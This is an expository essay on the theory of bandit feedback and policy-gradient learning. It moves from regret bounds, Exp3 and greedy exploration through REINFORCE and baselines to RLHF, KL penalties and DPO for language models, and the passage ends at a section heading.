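In the worst case, regret after *T* tries with *K* actions grows like √(*T* ln *K*) with full feedback and like √(*TK*) with bandit feedback. *Stochastic One-Sided Full-Information Bandit* (2019) proves that no method can improve on the first rate, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the proof for the second. For 10,000 tries the formulas come to:

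| Number of actions | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 152 | 316 |
| 100 | 215 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 303 | 10,000 |

With 100 actions, the regret is nearly five times as large when the learner sees only the chosen action's score as it is with full feedback. With 10,000 actions, the bandit figure equals the number of tries, so the formula guarantees nothing, which is expected because the learner has only one try per action. With full feedback, going from 100 to 10,000 actions increases the regret by less than half.

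These formulas leave out constant factors, which can make a large difference. For 100 actions (*K*) and 10,000 tries (*T*), Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that every learner loses at least √(*TK*)/20, or 50, on some problem. They also prove that a well-known method called Exp3 loses at most √(2*TK* ln *K*), or about 3,035. The table is a better guide to how the loss changes with the number of actions than to its size in any particular problem.

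Suppose 99 arms succeed 50% of the time and one succeeds 60% of the time. If a learner spreads 10,000 tries evenly over the 100 arms, each arm gets 100. An arm with a 50% rate will often succeed 55 times out of 100 by luck, and a few of the 99 will probably reach 60. The learner therefore can't reliably pick out the better arm, and missing it loses an average of 0.1 successes per try, or 1,000 over 10,000 tries. With full feedback, the learner would see 10,000 results for every arm. Luck would then move each arm's average by only about half a percentage point, so even an arm only 2 points better would stand out.

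In the Lai–Robbins setting, the gap between the arms stays fixed as the number of tries grows. In this worst case, the gap is whatever size causes the largest total loss for the number of tries available. A much bigger gap would be easy to detect, and missing a much smaller one would lose little reward.

Exp3 can cope even when the casino's owner sets the rewards in advance to mislead the player. The learner chooses an action at random, with known probabilities, and sees only that action's loss. To estimate the losses of all the actions, it divides the loss it saw by the probability of the action it took, and records 0 for the others. If it had a 25% chance of taking an action with a loss of 0.8, it records 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 when it takes the action and 0 when it doesn't. The average is 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8, which is correct, but the individual estimates are noisy. If the probability had been 1%,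 the learner would record a loss of 80 whenever it took the action. The factor of *K* in the bandit formula comes from this noise. The learner can't estimate the loss of an action it has no chance of taking.

### Being told only "right" or "wrong"

In 2008 Sham Kakade, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ambuj Tewari compared learning from labels with learning from grades. A learner has to sort examples, such as photographs, into *K* classes. In one version it receives the correct class after each prediction. In the other it receives only a signal of whether its prediction was right. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second version with a human rater who sees a photograph and one of more than 10,000 possible labels, and says whether the label fits.

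The answer "right" identifies the class, but "wrong" rules out only one of the *K* classes. Suppose there are 100 classes and the photographs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise the class of each. If it hears the correct class after its first attempt, it makes at most one mistake per photograph. If it hears only "right" or "wrong", it has to try the labels one at a time, and it makes 49.5 mistakes per photograph on average if every class is equally likely.

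Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved bounds on how many more errors a learner makes when it is told only whether its guess was right, rather than the correct class. They compare the learner with the best rule in a fixed set of rules for assigning *K* classes. If one rule makes no mistakes, right-or-wrong feedback multiplies the learner's errors by at most 8*K* ln *K*, and for some sets of rules by at least (*K* − 1)/2. With 100 classes, those factors are about 3,700 and 49.5. If no rule is perfect, the feedback multiplies the errors beyond those of the best rule by only about √*K*, or 10 for 100 classes, ignoring logarithms. This factor is smaller because the learner makes many such errors even when it is told the correct class.

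*Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) traces the first bound of order *K* log *K* to a 1999 paper by Auer and Long about deterministic learners, and proves a similar result for randomized ones. Kakade and his coauthors conjectured in their 2008 paper that for linear classifiers, with the number of classes and the difficulty of separating them held fixed, regret under right-or-wrong feedback would grow like √*T*. Daniely and Halbertal showed that this was correct up to a logarithmic factor.

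For a small set of rules, the price can nearly vanish. Erez and colleagues proved that if |H| is the number of rules, the best achievable regret is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of

|H| + √*T* and √(*KT* log |H|).

With 200 rules, 100 classes and 10,000 examples, the first expression is 200 + 100 = 300 and the second is about 2,300. With a million examples, the first is 200 + 1,000. The √*T* term also applies to a learner that is told the labels, so right-or-wrong feedback adds only a fixed term of about 200, which matters less as the examples accumulate. Erez and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because earlier bounds had all multiplied the regret by √*K*.

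The result depends on each example having only one correct class, or at most a few. Feedback of "wrong" then counts against every rule that would have given the same label, and feedback of "right" counts against every rule that would have given a different one. Once the number of rules exceeds about √(*KT*), the full factor of √*K* returns, and no method can avoid it. In this example the threshold is 1,000 rules, which is a tiny set by the standards of machine learning.

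### When a learner can do without exploring

The case for exploration assumes that one arm's score gives no information about the others. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly what a learner has to know for greedy choice to succeed. A greedy learner can get stuck on an inferior arm only if there is what they call a decoy, a possible state of the world in which that arm keeps its true average but is the best arm. For example, a learner that keeps taking the 40% arm sees the same results whether the other arm's rate is 80% or 10%, and it would be right to stay if the rate were 10%.

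They assume that the learner has a finite list of possible states of the world and always acts on the one that best fits its data. The regret of greedy choice grows only logarithmically if the list contains no decoy. If there is a decoy, a learner that starts by trying each arm once has some chance of taking the decoy arm forever. This chance may be very small, so a greedy method that fails by their definition could still work well on nearly every run.

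A learner that knows the maximum score can avoid getting stuck on an inferior action. If it knows that the best arm succeeds 80% of the time, it can tell that an arm whose average settles near 40% is not the best one, and it will move on. On a question with one right answer, it can stop searching once an answer scores 1. It still has to search until then, and if only one of 100 actions scores 1, it may have to try the 99 others first. It needs no special rule to make it explore, because after each failure it knows to try something else.

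Knowing how the arms are related can have the same effect. If the learner knows that two success rates add up to 120% and finds that one is 40%, it can work out that the other is 80%. Such relations also reduce the regret from exploring. Mannor and Shamir studied problems in which taking one arm also reveals the scores of its neighbours. If 100 advertisements fall into ten groups, and showing one reveals how the rest of its group would have done, the regret depends on the number of groups rather than the number of advertisements. Over 10,000 tries, it is about √(10 × 10,000) = 316 instead of √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

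But most of the relations that researchers commonly assume don't prevent greedy choice from failing. Slivkins and colleagues show that it fails on almost all problems in which an arm's average reward is a linear function of its known features, and on almost all in which similar arms have similar rewards. They also show that where greedy choice succeeds, so does any method that avoids arms it has already identified as inferior. Those problems are easy enough that the learner doesn't need a clever way of exploring.

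Greedy choice does much better when the learner faces a different situation each time. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) considers a learner who sees some facts about each person, such as a medical record, before choosing an arm. The facts form a list of numbers, and each arm's average reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights that differ between arms. Suppose the learner underestimates treatment B. If the patients are varied enough, B will still look better for some of them. The learner gives it to those patients, and their results correct the estimate.

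Bastani and colleagues call the condition covariate diversity. It requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector *u*, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[*XX*ᵀ · 1{*X*ᵀ*u* ≥ 0}]

is at least λ₀. Here *u* stands for the difference between the estimated weights of the two arms, and the indicator 1{…} picks out the people for whom one arm looks at least as good as the other. The condition therefore says that whatever the current estimates are, these people vary enough in every respect for the learner to work out all the weights. With two arms, Bastani and colleagues prove that greedy regret then grows at the best possible rate. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) adds that under similar conditions, greedy choice almost matches the best average regret of any method on the same problem.

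With three or more arms the guarantee is weaker, presumably because an arm can look second best for everyone and so never be tried. Greedy choice still succeeds with some probability, but on average its regret can grow in proportion to the number of tries. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and switches to a method that explores only if a statistical test indicates that its estimates aren't improving as fast as they should. They argue that this matters in medicine, where it may be unethical to give a patient anything but the treatment that looks best.

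They also cite a large comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400. Slivkins and colleagues consider the results of the large-scale experiments mixed, because some settings confirmed the need to explore. Their theory suggests that greedy choice works only if contexts vary and the rewards follow a fairly simple formula. If the learner can assume only that similar people respond similarly, greedy choice fails on almost all problems, however varied the people are. The experiments are good evidence that deliberate exploration is often unnecessary, but when greedy choice works well, the learner still tries both arms because people differ.

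Finally, somebody else may have done the exploring. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them mild cases and half severe. The doctors chose between treatments A and B at random, but gave B to 50% of the mild cases and only 10% of the severe ones:

| | Recovered on A | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 230 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| Severe cases | 225 of 450 | 20 of 50 |

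B had a higher overall recovery rate than A, 82% against 65%, only because the doctors gave it mostly to mild cases. We can correct for this as Exp3 does, by dividing each recovery by the probability that the patient would get that treatment. This gives 225/0.5 + 20/0.1 = 650 recoveries per 1,000 patients for B and 230/0.5 + 225/0.9 = 710 for A. A learner with these records can conclude that A is better without treating anyone else.

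This requires the doctors to have recorded the probabilities, or at least everything their choices depended on. Trying both treatments also still meant that some patients got the worse one. And if the doctors never gave a third treatment, its results can't be calculated from the records.

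## Learning from one's own samples and from long sequences, 1992 to 2021

Most bandit methods keep a separate estimate for every action. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so developers use policy gradient methods, which adjust the model's probabilities directly. These methods raise the probability of sampled actions that scored above a baseline and lower the probability of those that scored below it. Ronald Williams introduced a general family of such methods, called REINFORCE, in 1992.

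### From a score to an update

Sutton and Barto present the simplest case as the gradient bandit algorithm. The learner keeps a number *H*(*a*) for each action, which they call its preference, and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula

π(*a*) = exp(*H*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*H*(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all actions *b*. A preference isn't an estimate of reward. Only the differences between preferences matter, so adding 1,000 to all of them would change nothing.

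After taking action *A* and receiving reward *R*, the learner changes every preference:

*H*(*A*) ← *H*(*A*) + α(*R* − *B*)(1 − π(*A*)),

*H*(*a*) ← *H*(*a*) − α(*R* − *B*)π(*a*) for every other action *a*.

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the changes, and *B* is the baseline, usually the average of the rewards so far.

Whether a reward makes an action more or less likely depends on the baseline, which here is the average of earlier rewards. Suppose there are three equally likely actions, α is 0.1, and the action taken scores 7.2. Its probability rises from 33% to 38% if earlier rewards averaged 5, but falls to 29% if they averaged 9.

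To see where the rule comes from, write *q*(*x*) for the average reward of action *x*. The policy's expected reward is then *J* = Σ π(*x*)*q*(*x*). To increase *J* as fast as possible, the learner should change each preference in proportion to its effect on *J*, which is

∂*J*/∂*H*(*a*) = Σ *q*(*x*) ∂π(*x*)/∂*H*(*a*).

The learner can't compute this sum, because it contains the average reward of every action. But we can multiply and divide each term by π(*x*). Since the derivative of π(*x*) divided by π(*x*) is the derivative of log π(*x*), we get

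∂*J*/∂*H*(*a*) = Σ π(*x*) *q*(*x*) ∂log π(*x*)/∂*H*(*a*).

This is an average over the actions that the policy would take, so the learner can take one action *A*, observe *R*, and use *R* × ∂log π(*A*)/∂*H*(*a*) as an estimate that is correct on average. For softmax, the derivative is 1 − π(*a*) if *a* is the action taken and −π(*a*) if it isn't, which gives the update rule above with *B* = 0.

We can subtract any baseline *B* from every *q*(*x*) without changing the gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1. A change in *H*(*a*) raises some probabilities and lowers others by the same total, so the terms containing *B* cancel. Sutton and Barto point out that *B* could be 0 or 1,000, as long as it doesn't depend on the action chosen.

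The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. Suppose a learner is equally likely to take either of two actions, one that always earns 5 and one that always earns 4. The exact gradient for the better action's preference is 0.25. Without a baseline, the estimate is +2.5 when the learner takes the better action and −2 when it takes the worse one. These average 0.25, but each is far from that value. With a baseline of 4.5, the estimate is 0.25 whichever action the learner takes. When Sutton and Barto raised the rewards in their ten-armed test to average about 4, the algorithm did much worse without a baseline than with one.

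The rule has the same form for a neural network, but it adjusts the network's weights instead of a list of preferences. Training changes the weights by α(*R* − *B*) times the gradient of log π(*A*) (the list of its derivatives with respect to all the weights), where *A* is now a whole response. Policy gradients need only the probabilities, while upper confidence bounds would need a measure of uncertainty for every response, which is hard to get from a large network.

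### A score compared with an answer

Suppose a prompt has exactly one correct response, which the model produces with probability *p*. It earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the expected reward is simply *p*. A learner that receives the correct response as an example would instead increase log *p*. The derivative of log *p* is the derivative of *p* divided by *p*, and so

∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*.

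The left side is the average update from scores, and the right side is the update from being told the answer, multiplied by *p*, the model's chance of finding the answer itself. Both kinds of feedback change the model in the same direction, but the average update from scores is only *p* times as large.

If *p* is 0.5, the average update from a score is half as large as the update from an answer. Half the tries succeed, and without a baseline, each success causes the same update as the answer would, while each failure causes none. If *p* is 0.0001, the average update is one ten-thousandth as large. On average, only one try in 10,000 succeeds, and there is a 37% chance that 10,000 tries will all fail. With a baseline, failures cause updates too, but the average update stays the same.

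The disadvantage of scores shrinks as learning proceeds, and nearly disappears once the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a single number θ determines *p* through *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the learning rate is 0.1, and every update has its average size. Raising *p* from 0.01% to 50% takes about 100 updates with answers and about 100,000 with scores. Raising it from 50% to 99% takes about 1,030 with answers and 1,080 with scores.

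A larger learning rate can't make up for a small *p*. Multiplying the learning rate by 10,000 would make the average update the right size, but the learner would still make no progress until its first success, and would then make one very large update.

Many prompts have several correct responses. If their probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, with total *P*, the expected reward is *P* and the average update is

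*p*₁ ∇log *p*₁ + *p*₂ ∇log *p*₂ + …

One advantage of scoring only the final answer to a mathematics problem is that the chance of success depends on the total probability of all correct responses. If 1,000 different correct responses each have a probability of 0.0001, one try in ten succeeds on average.

But the update weights each response in proportion to its probability. If one correct response has a probability of 9% and another 1%, the first gets nine times the weight, even if a teacher would have shown the second. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, call the process "self-reinforcing". When two actions have the same above-average reward, the average update increases the ratio of the larger probability to the smaller, so the action that starts out more probable eventually displaces the other.

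### Early luck

A policy gradient learner explores without a special rule, because it draws its actions at random. It tries an action that has a 1% probability about once in 100 draws. But training changes these probabilities, so early results affect how much the learner explores later.

With the two arms that succeed 80% and 40% of the time, a learner with equal starting probabilities, a learning rate of 1 and no baseline can come to favor the worse arm by chance. If it tries the worse arm first and succeeds, its probability of choosing that arm again rises to 73%. A second success in a row raises the probability to 82%, and a third to 87%. About 2% of runs start with these three successes. The learner then tries the better arm only 13% of the time, although it has no evidence about that arm. An upper confidence bound would push the learner toward the better arm, because its bonus grows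 for a neglected arm.

In this example the learner will still recover fairly soon. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that with a popular variant, the natural policy gradient, it may never recover. This variant divides the update for a sampled action by that action's probability, so that learning doesn't slow down when the probability is small. They tested it on two arms with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. Even the worse arm's reward is 1 above this baseline, so taking that arm makes it more likely to be taken again. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates, the share of runs that settled on the worse arm rose with the learning rate, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

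The rewards contained no noise, so the only randomness was in which arm the learner drew. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour "committal", because the learner becomes more likely to repeat whichever arm it has just drawn, good or bad. A baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented it, since drawing the worse arm would then have made the learner less likely to draw it again.

Chung and colleagues showed that it can be a mistake to choose the baseline that makes updates least noisy, as researchers usually had. With three arms that give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the least noisy baseline can fall below 0.7. The second-best arm then counts as a success each time the learner takes it, and the learner can settle on it permanently. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes every update favour the best arm and guarantees that the learner eventually settles on that arm, even though the updates are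 noisier. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what reward the best arm gives.

They also proved that the learner can avoid the trap by drawing actions from a distribution other than the one it is training. It corrects for the difference by dividing by the probabilities it used, as Exp3 does. If each action's probability of being drawn shrinks more slowly than 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of tries so far, the policy converges to the best action with any bounded baseline. The learner is again exploring deliberately, as in epsilon-greedy.

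### What the proofs guarantee

Mathematicians have studied two versions of the policy gradient. The exact version uses the true average reward of every action. A learner with that information could just pick the best action, but the exact version is useful because it shows which difficulties come from the update rule and not from unlucky samples. In the sampled version, the learner sees only the reward of the action it takes.

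Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, with exact gradients, the policy always converges to the best action and its shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. If the *K* actions start out equally likely, rewards are between 0 and 1 and the learning rate is 0.4, the shortfall after *t* updates is at most 5*K*²/*t*. For ten actions and 10,000 updates, this bound is 0.05. They also proved that the shortfall can't shrink faster than order 1/*t*.

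The starting probabilities can greatly affect how many updates the policy needs. Mei and colleagues ran the exact method on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best action started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy moved to the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

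This happens because the gradient for an action's preference is its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. In the bad start the average reward is 0.149, so the gradient is 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.038 for the second-best. The second-best action's gradient is more than four times as large because that action is more likely. Once it has nearly all the probability, the average is about 0.9, and the best action is both rare and only 0.1 above average.

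Mei and colleagues also studied adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its probabilities. With exact gradients, the bonus makes convergence much faster, but to a different policy. With a bonus of strength 0.1, the final probabilities in this example would be 73% for the best action and 27% for the second-best. The bonus also does not depend on how much the learner knows about each action.

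In a second paper, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, compared exact and sampled gradients and found that the ranking of methods reverses:

| | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Converges to the best action, with a shortfall of order 1/*t* | Converges to the best action |
| Natural policy gradient | Converges to the best action exponentially fast | May settle on a worse action forever |

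This happens because the methods stop trying other actions at different rates. Suppose that each time the learner takes a certain action, the combined probability of all the others halves, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The chance that it never tries anything else is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, which is about 29%. If the combined probability instead falls through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of trying nothing else in *n* tries is 1/(*n* + 1), which goes to zero. The sampled natural gradient behaves like the first case and the plain gradient like the second. The plain gradient slows down near certainty because its update contains the factor 1 − π(*A*).

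Mei and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. A method can't be both certain to find the best action and faster than order 1/*t* unless it has outside information that lets it treat the best action differently from the others. Running a fast method several times and keeping the best result makes failure less likely. If 22% of runs fail, three independent runs all fail only about 1% of the time. The 2021 results assume positive rewards without noise, which Mei and colleagues describe as a significant limitation.

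Later work resolved much of this problem. The 2023 paper by Mei and colleagues proves that, even with noisy rewards, the plain sampled method converges to the best action with probability 1 if the learning rate is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant learning rate, as long as no two actions have the same average reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that the natural policy gradient also converges if the baseline is the policy's current expected reward.

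The learner may still take an unreasonably long time to find the best action. The 2023 paper calls the method's behavior "weak exploration" and proves that on some problems, the learner makes almost no progress for a number of steps proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the starting probability of the best action. In simulations with ten actions, where the best action started with a probability of 2% or 3%, the learner went through long stretches without improvement. Using the average reward as a baseline made these stretches worse. The learner was mostly taking a fairly good action, so the baseline was close to that action's reward, and the best action looked only slightly better than average when the learner finally tried it.

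Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, worked out how much regret this causes. For two arms with rewards between −1 and 1, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of tries, *T*, if the learning rate is slightly below the gap between the arms' averages. With a gap of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, their bound on regret is about 120 over a million tries, compared with a regret of 50,000 for choosing at random. But if the learning rate is above the gap, regret can be much higher on some problems. With the same gap and a learning rate of 1, it can grow roughly as *T*^0.9, almost as fast as it would without learning. In their experiments, most runs either converged to the best arm or kept neglecting it until the end.

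So the learner needs to know the gap in advance, as with exploring first. With more arms, the learning rate must also shrink in proportion to their number. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that a rate proportional to the smallest gap divided by the number of arms is low enough. However, one term in their regret bound grows exponentially with the number of arms. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proved a bound without such a term, but it requires a rate that shrinks with the square of the smallest gap, which Lattimore calls "disappointing".

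These bounds are no use for a language model with 10^54 possible ten-token responses. They treat each action as having a separate preference. A language model's responses all depend on the same weights, so raising the probability of one response also raises that of similar ones. This presumably makes learning much easier than the theory suggests, but it can't help a model that never samples anything good.

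### A lock with twenty steps

Long sequences make the starting probability of success very small. For example, a lock might open only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between left and right. The learner makes all 20 choices and then finds out only whether the lock has opened. A learner that chooses at random opens it once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tries on average. A teacher who knows the combination can give it in 20 labels, one for each step.

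A policy gradient learner that starts with equal probabilities does no better than random until it first opens the lock. Every failed try scores 0 and the average score is also 0, so the probabilities don't change. After 100,000 tries, it still has a 91% chance of never having opened the lock. A learner that kept a list and never repeated a sequence would still need about 524,000 tries on average. Cleverer exploration can't help much, because each failure rules out only one sequence.

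The first success strengthens all 20 correct choices at once, because the logarithm of a sequence's probability is a sum with one term for each step. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, a reward of 1 raises the probability of each correct choice from 50% to 73%. The chance of opening the lock on the next try rises from about 1 in a million to 0.73²⁰, or about 1 in 530.

In general, a modest improvement at every step has an enormous effect on the whole sequence:

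| Chance of the correct choice at each step | Average number of tries per success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 |
| 60% | 27,351 |
| 70% | 1,253 |
| 80% | 87 |
| 90% | 8 |

A model that has learned from examples to choose correctly 90% of the time at each step can therefore learn easily from scores, while a model that guesses can hardly learn from them.

The problem is hard because the learner gets only one score for the whole sequence. If the lock clicked after each correct choice, the feedback would still be evaluative, but the learner would make at most 20 wrong choices before finding the combination. With only a final score, a sequence with 19 correct choices earns 0, the same as a sequence with none.

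Writing text has the same structure. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes it as a process in which the only randomness is in the model's own choices of token, and typically every step except the last earns a reward of 0. Text is easier because many different responses may be acceptable, but harder because each step has thousands of options instead of two.

The problem remains even when the learner has exact gradients. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), in some problems with many states, the exact softmax policy gradient is certain to converge but takes exponential time to get close to the best policy. This happens when the probability of the best action gets close to zero. In the lock, the exact gradient points towards the right combination from the start, but it is about a millionth the size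 of the gradient from being told the answer.

Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, proved a gap between learning from an expert and learning from rewards. They considered a tree in which each try follows one path from the root to a leaf. If the tree has *S* states and the learner makes *N* tries, every reinforcement learning method has a regret of at least order √(*SN*) on some such problem. If an expert provides the long-run value of both choices at each state the learner reaches, the regret is only of order log *S*.

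A tree with 20 levels of choices has about 2.1 million states. Ignoring constants, getting the average regret per try down to 0.1 takes about 210 million tries with reinforcement learning from rewards and 146 with the expert. The expert in this comparison is a very good teacher that knows the eventual consequences of every choice and can comment on any situation the learner gets into.

### Early text generation

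Researchers met this problem when they first tried to use scores to train neural networks to write text. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked on translation, summarisation and image captions. In the usual instructive training, a model always continued from correct words, but when it wrote by itself, it had to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. The usual quality measures also applied to whole texts rather than single words. BLEU, for example, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one.

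They therefore wanted to use BLEU and similar measures as rewards, with REINFORCE. Starting from a random policy was hopeless, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible texts of 20 words, and practically all of them are nonsense that scores about the same. So they first trained the model on correct texts in the usual way, and only then added the rewards.

Even then, they introduced REINFORCE gradually. At first the model continued to learn from the correct text for most of each sentence, and REINFORCE trained only the last few words. They then moved the boundary back until REINFORCE covered the whole sentence. This is like a teacher making the first 18 choices in the lock, so that one random try in four succeeds, and handing over earlier choices once the learner has mastered the later ones. On German-to-English translation, the method raised the BLEU score from 17.7 to 20.7.

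Such improvements made reward training popular in translation, but it wasn't clear what the models were learning from the rewards. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the training mostly reinforced words that were already likely. Training could move the correct word into first place if the model already ranked it near the top, but a correct word ranked further down usually stayed there, and they estimated that raising it would take impractically long. We should expect this from the scaling by *p*, because the model rarely samples an unlikely word and so rarely gets a score for it.

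Choshen and colleagues also replaced the real reward with a constant, and the BLEU score improved by nearly as much. A constant reward contains no information about translation quality, but without a baseline, each update still raises the probability of whatever the model has just sampled. These updates cancel out on average but not in any single run, so the probabilities drift. They drift most slowly near 0% and 100%, so they tend to end up there, usually in favour of the words that were likely to begin with. The researchers concluded that some of the reported gains might come from this sharpening of probabilities and have little to do with the reward.

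In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tried a wider range of settings, including adapting a model to a new kind of text, and found evidence against this conclusion. Their results depended heavily on how much the model explored and how they scaled the rewards. The weaknesses Choshen and colleagues found were therefore at least partly due to how they had trained their models.

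## Language models scored on their own responses, 2017 to 2026

The translation researchers could compute rewards with a formula, BLEU, which needs only a human translation for comparison. Nobody has a formula for how helpful an explanation of a tax form is, but people can usually tell which of two explanations is better. The first widely used method of training language models on scores turned such judgements into rewards.

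### From preferences to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Learners in these settings can need thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could grade, so people judged less than 1% of it. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their judgements and graded the rest.

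The judges watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Christiano and colleagues had found that people compare more consistently than they score. The reward model assigns the two clips total rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, and they trained it to fit

P(first clip wins) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

A clip whose total predicted reward is 1 higher than another's should win 73% of comparisons between them, and one whose total is 3 higher should win 95%. A policy gradient method trained the learner on the predicted rewards while people continued to compare clips. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, and nobody had to demonstrate a backflip or define one in terms of joint angles.

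In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-3. They began with instructive feedback, training GPT-3 to reproduce good responses that about 40 contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of 33,000 other prompts. Ranking nine responses together is efficient because it gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons with the formula above, using responses in place of clips.

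In the last stage, the model wrote its own responses to 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment" because each prompt leads to one response and one reward. They trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. PPO's baseline is the reward predicted by another network.

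As in the translation work, demonstrations came first to make good responses likely enough to sample. Training on scores then improved the model further, and contractors preferred its responses to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, and to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The rewards were still far from perfect. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by people whose comparisons they had not been trained on.

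### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those that people compared. If training moves the policy far from them, it may reach text that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises the average of

*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward model's score for response *y*, π is the current policy, π₀ is the model after training on the demonstrations, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has doubled a response's probability, the penalty for that response is 0.69β.

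The best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

Suppose a good response starts with a probability of 1% and scores 1, while every other response scores 0. The best policy produces the good response 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1, 60% of the time with β = 0.2, and 7% of the time with β = 0.5.

The penalty both helps and limits exploration. Under the formula, two responses that score equally keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. Without the penalty, the more probable one tends to displace the other, so the penalty helps the model keep sampling both. But it also keeps unusual responses rare unless they score much better than common ones, and a response with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero.

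The penalty works like the entropy bonus described earlier, except that it pulls the policy towards the starting model instead of towards equal probabilities. Neither one specifically favours untested responses.

Developers of models that reason at length have mostly weakened the penalty. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, β was 0.001, and the company replaced π₀ with the current model every 400 steps to balance exploration against stability. With β this small, a reward difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of e^1000, so the penalty presumably affected the speed of training more than its end result. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. In both cases a program checked the answers,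 so there was less need to guard against an unreliable reward model.

### Comparisons that somebody else sampled

The formula for the best policy also removes the need for a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. For each pair, it raises the probability of the better response relative to the other, measuring both against the starting model. In basic DPO, the model generates no responses during training.

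This takes little computation, but it makes the learner depend on whoever sampled the responses, much as the learner with hospital records depended on the doctors' choices of treatment. If both responses in every pair are mediocre, training only favours the better of the two. If the model then develops a new fault, no pair in the set will correct it.

A reward model has a similar weakness if people stop supplying comparisons. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. As the learner improved, it reached situations the early clips had not covered, where the predicted rewards were often wrong. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies.

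In 2025, Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared training language models on fixed responses with training on fresh ones, for both mathematics and general instructions. Versions of DPO that drew new responses from the model as it trained clearly beat the version with a fixed set, and did about as well as the policy gradient method the researchers tried. Updating the sampling model periodically was enough, so the responses only had to be roughly current.

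Training can work despite some kinds of mismatch between the model that samples and the model being trained, but not others. According to the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), runs can collapse because the sampling and training software compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. A common correction is to multiply each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities.

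### Rewards that a program can check

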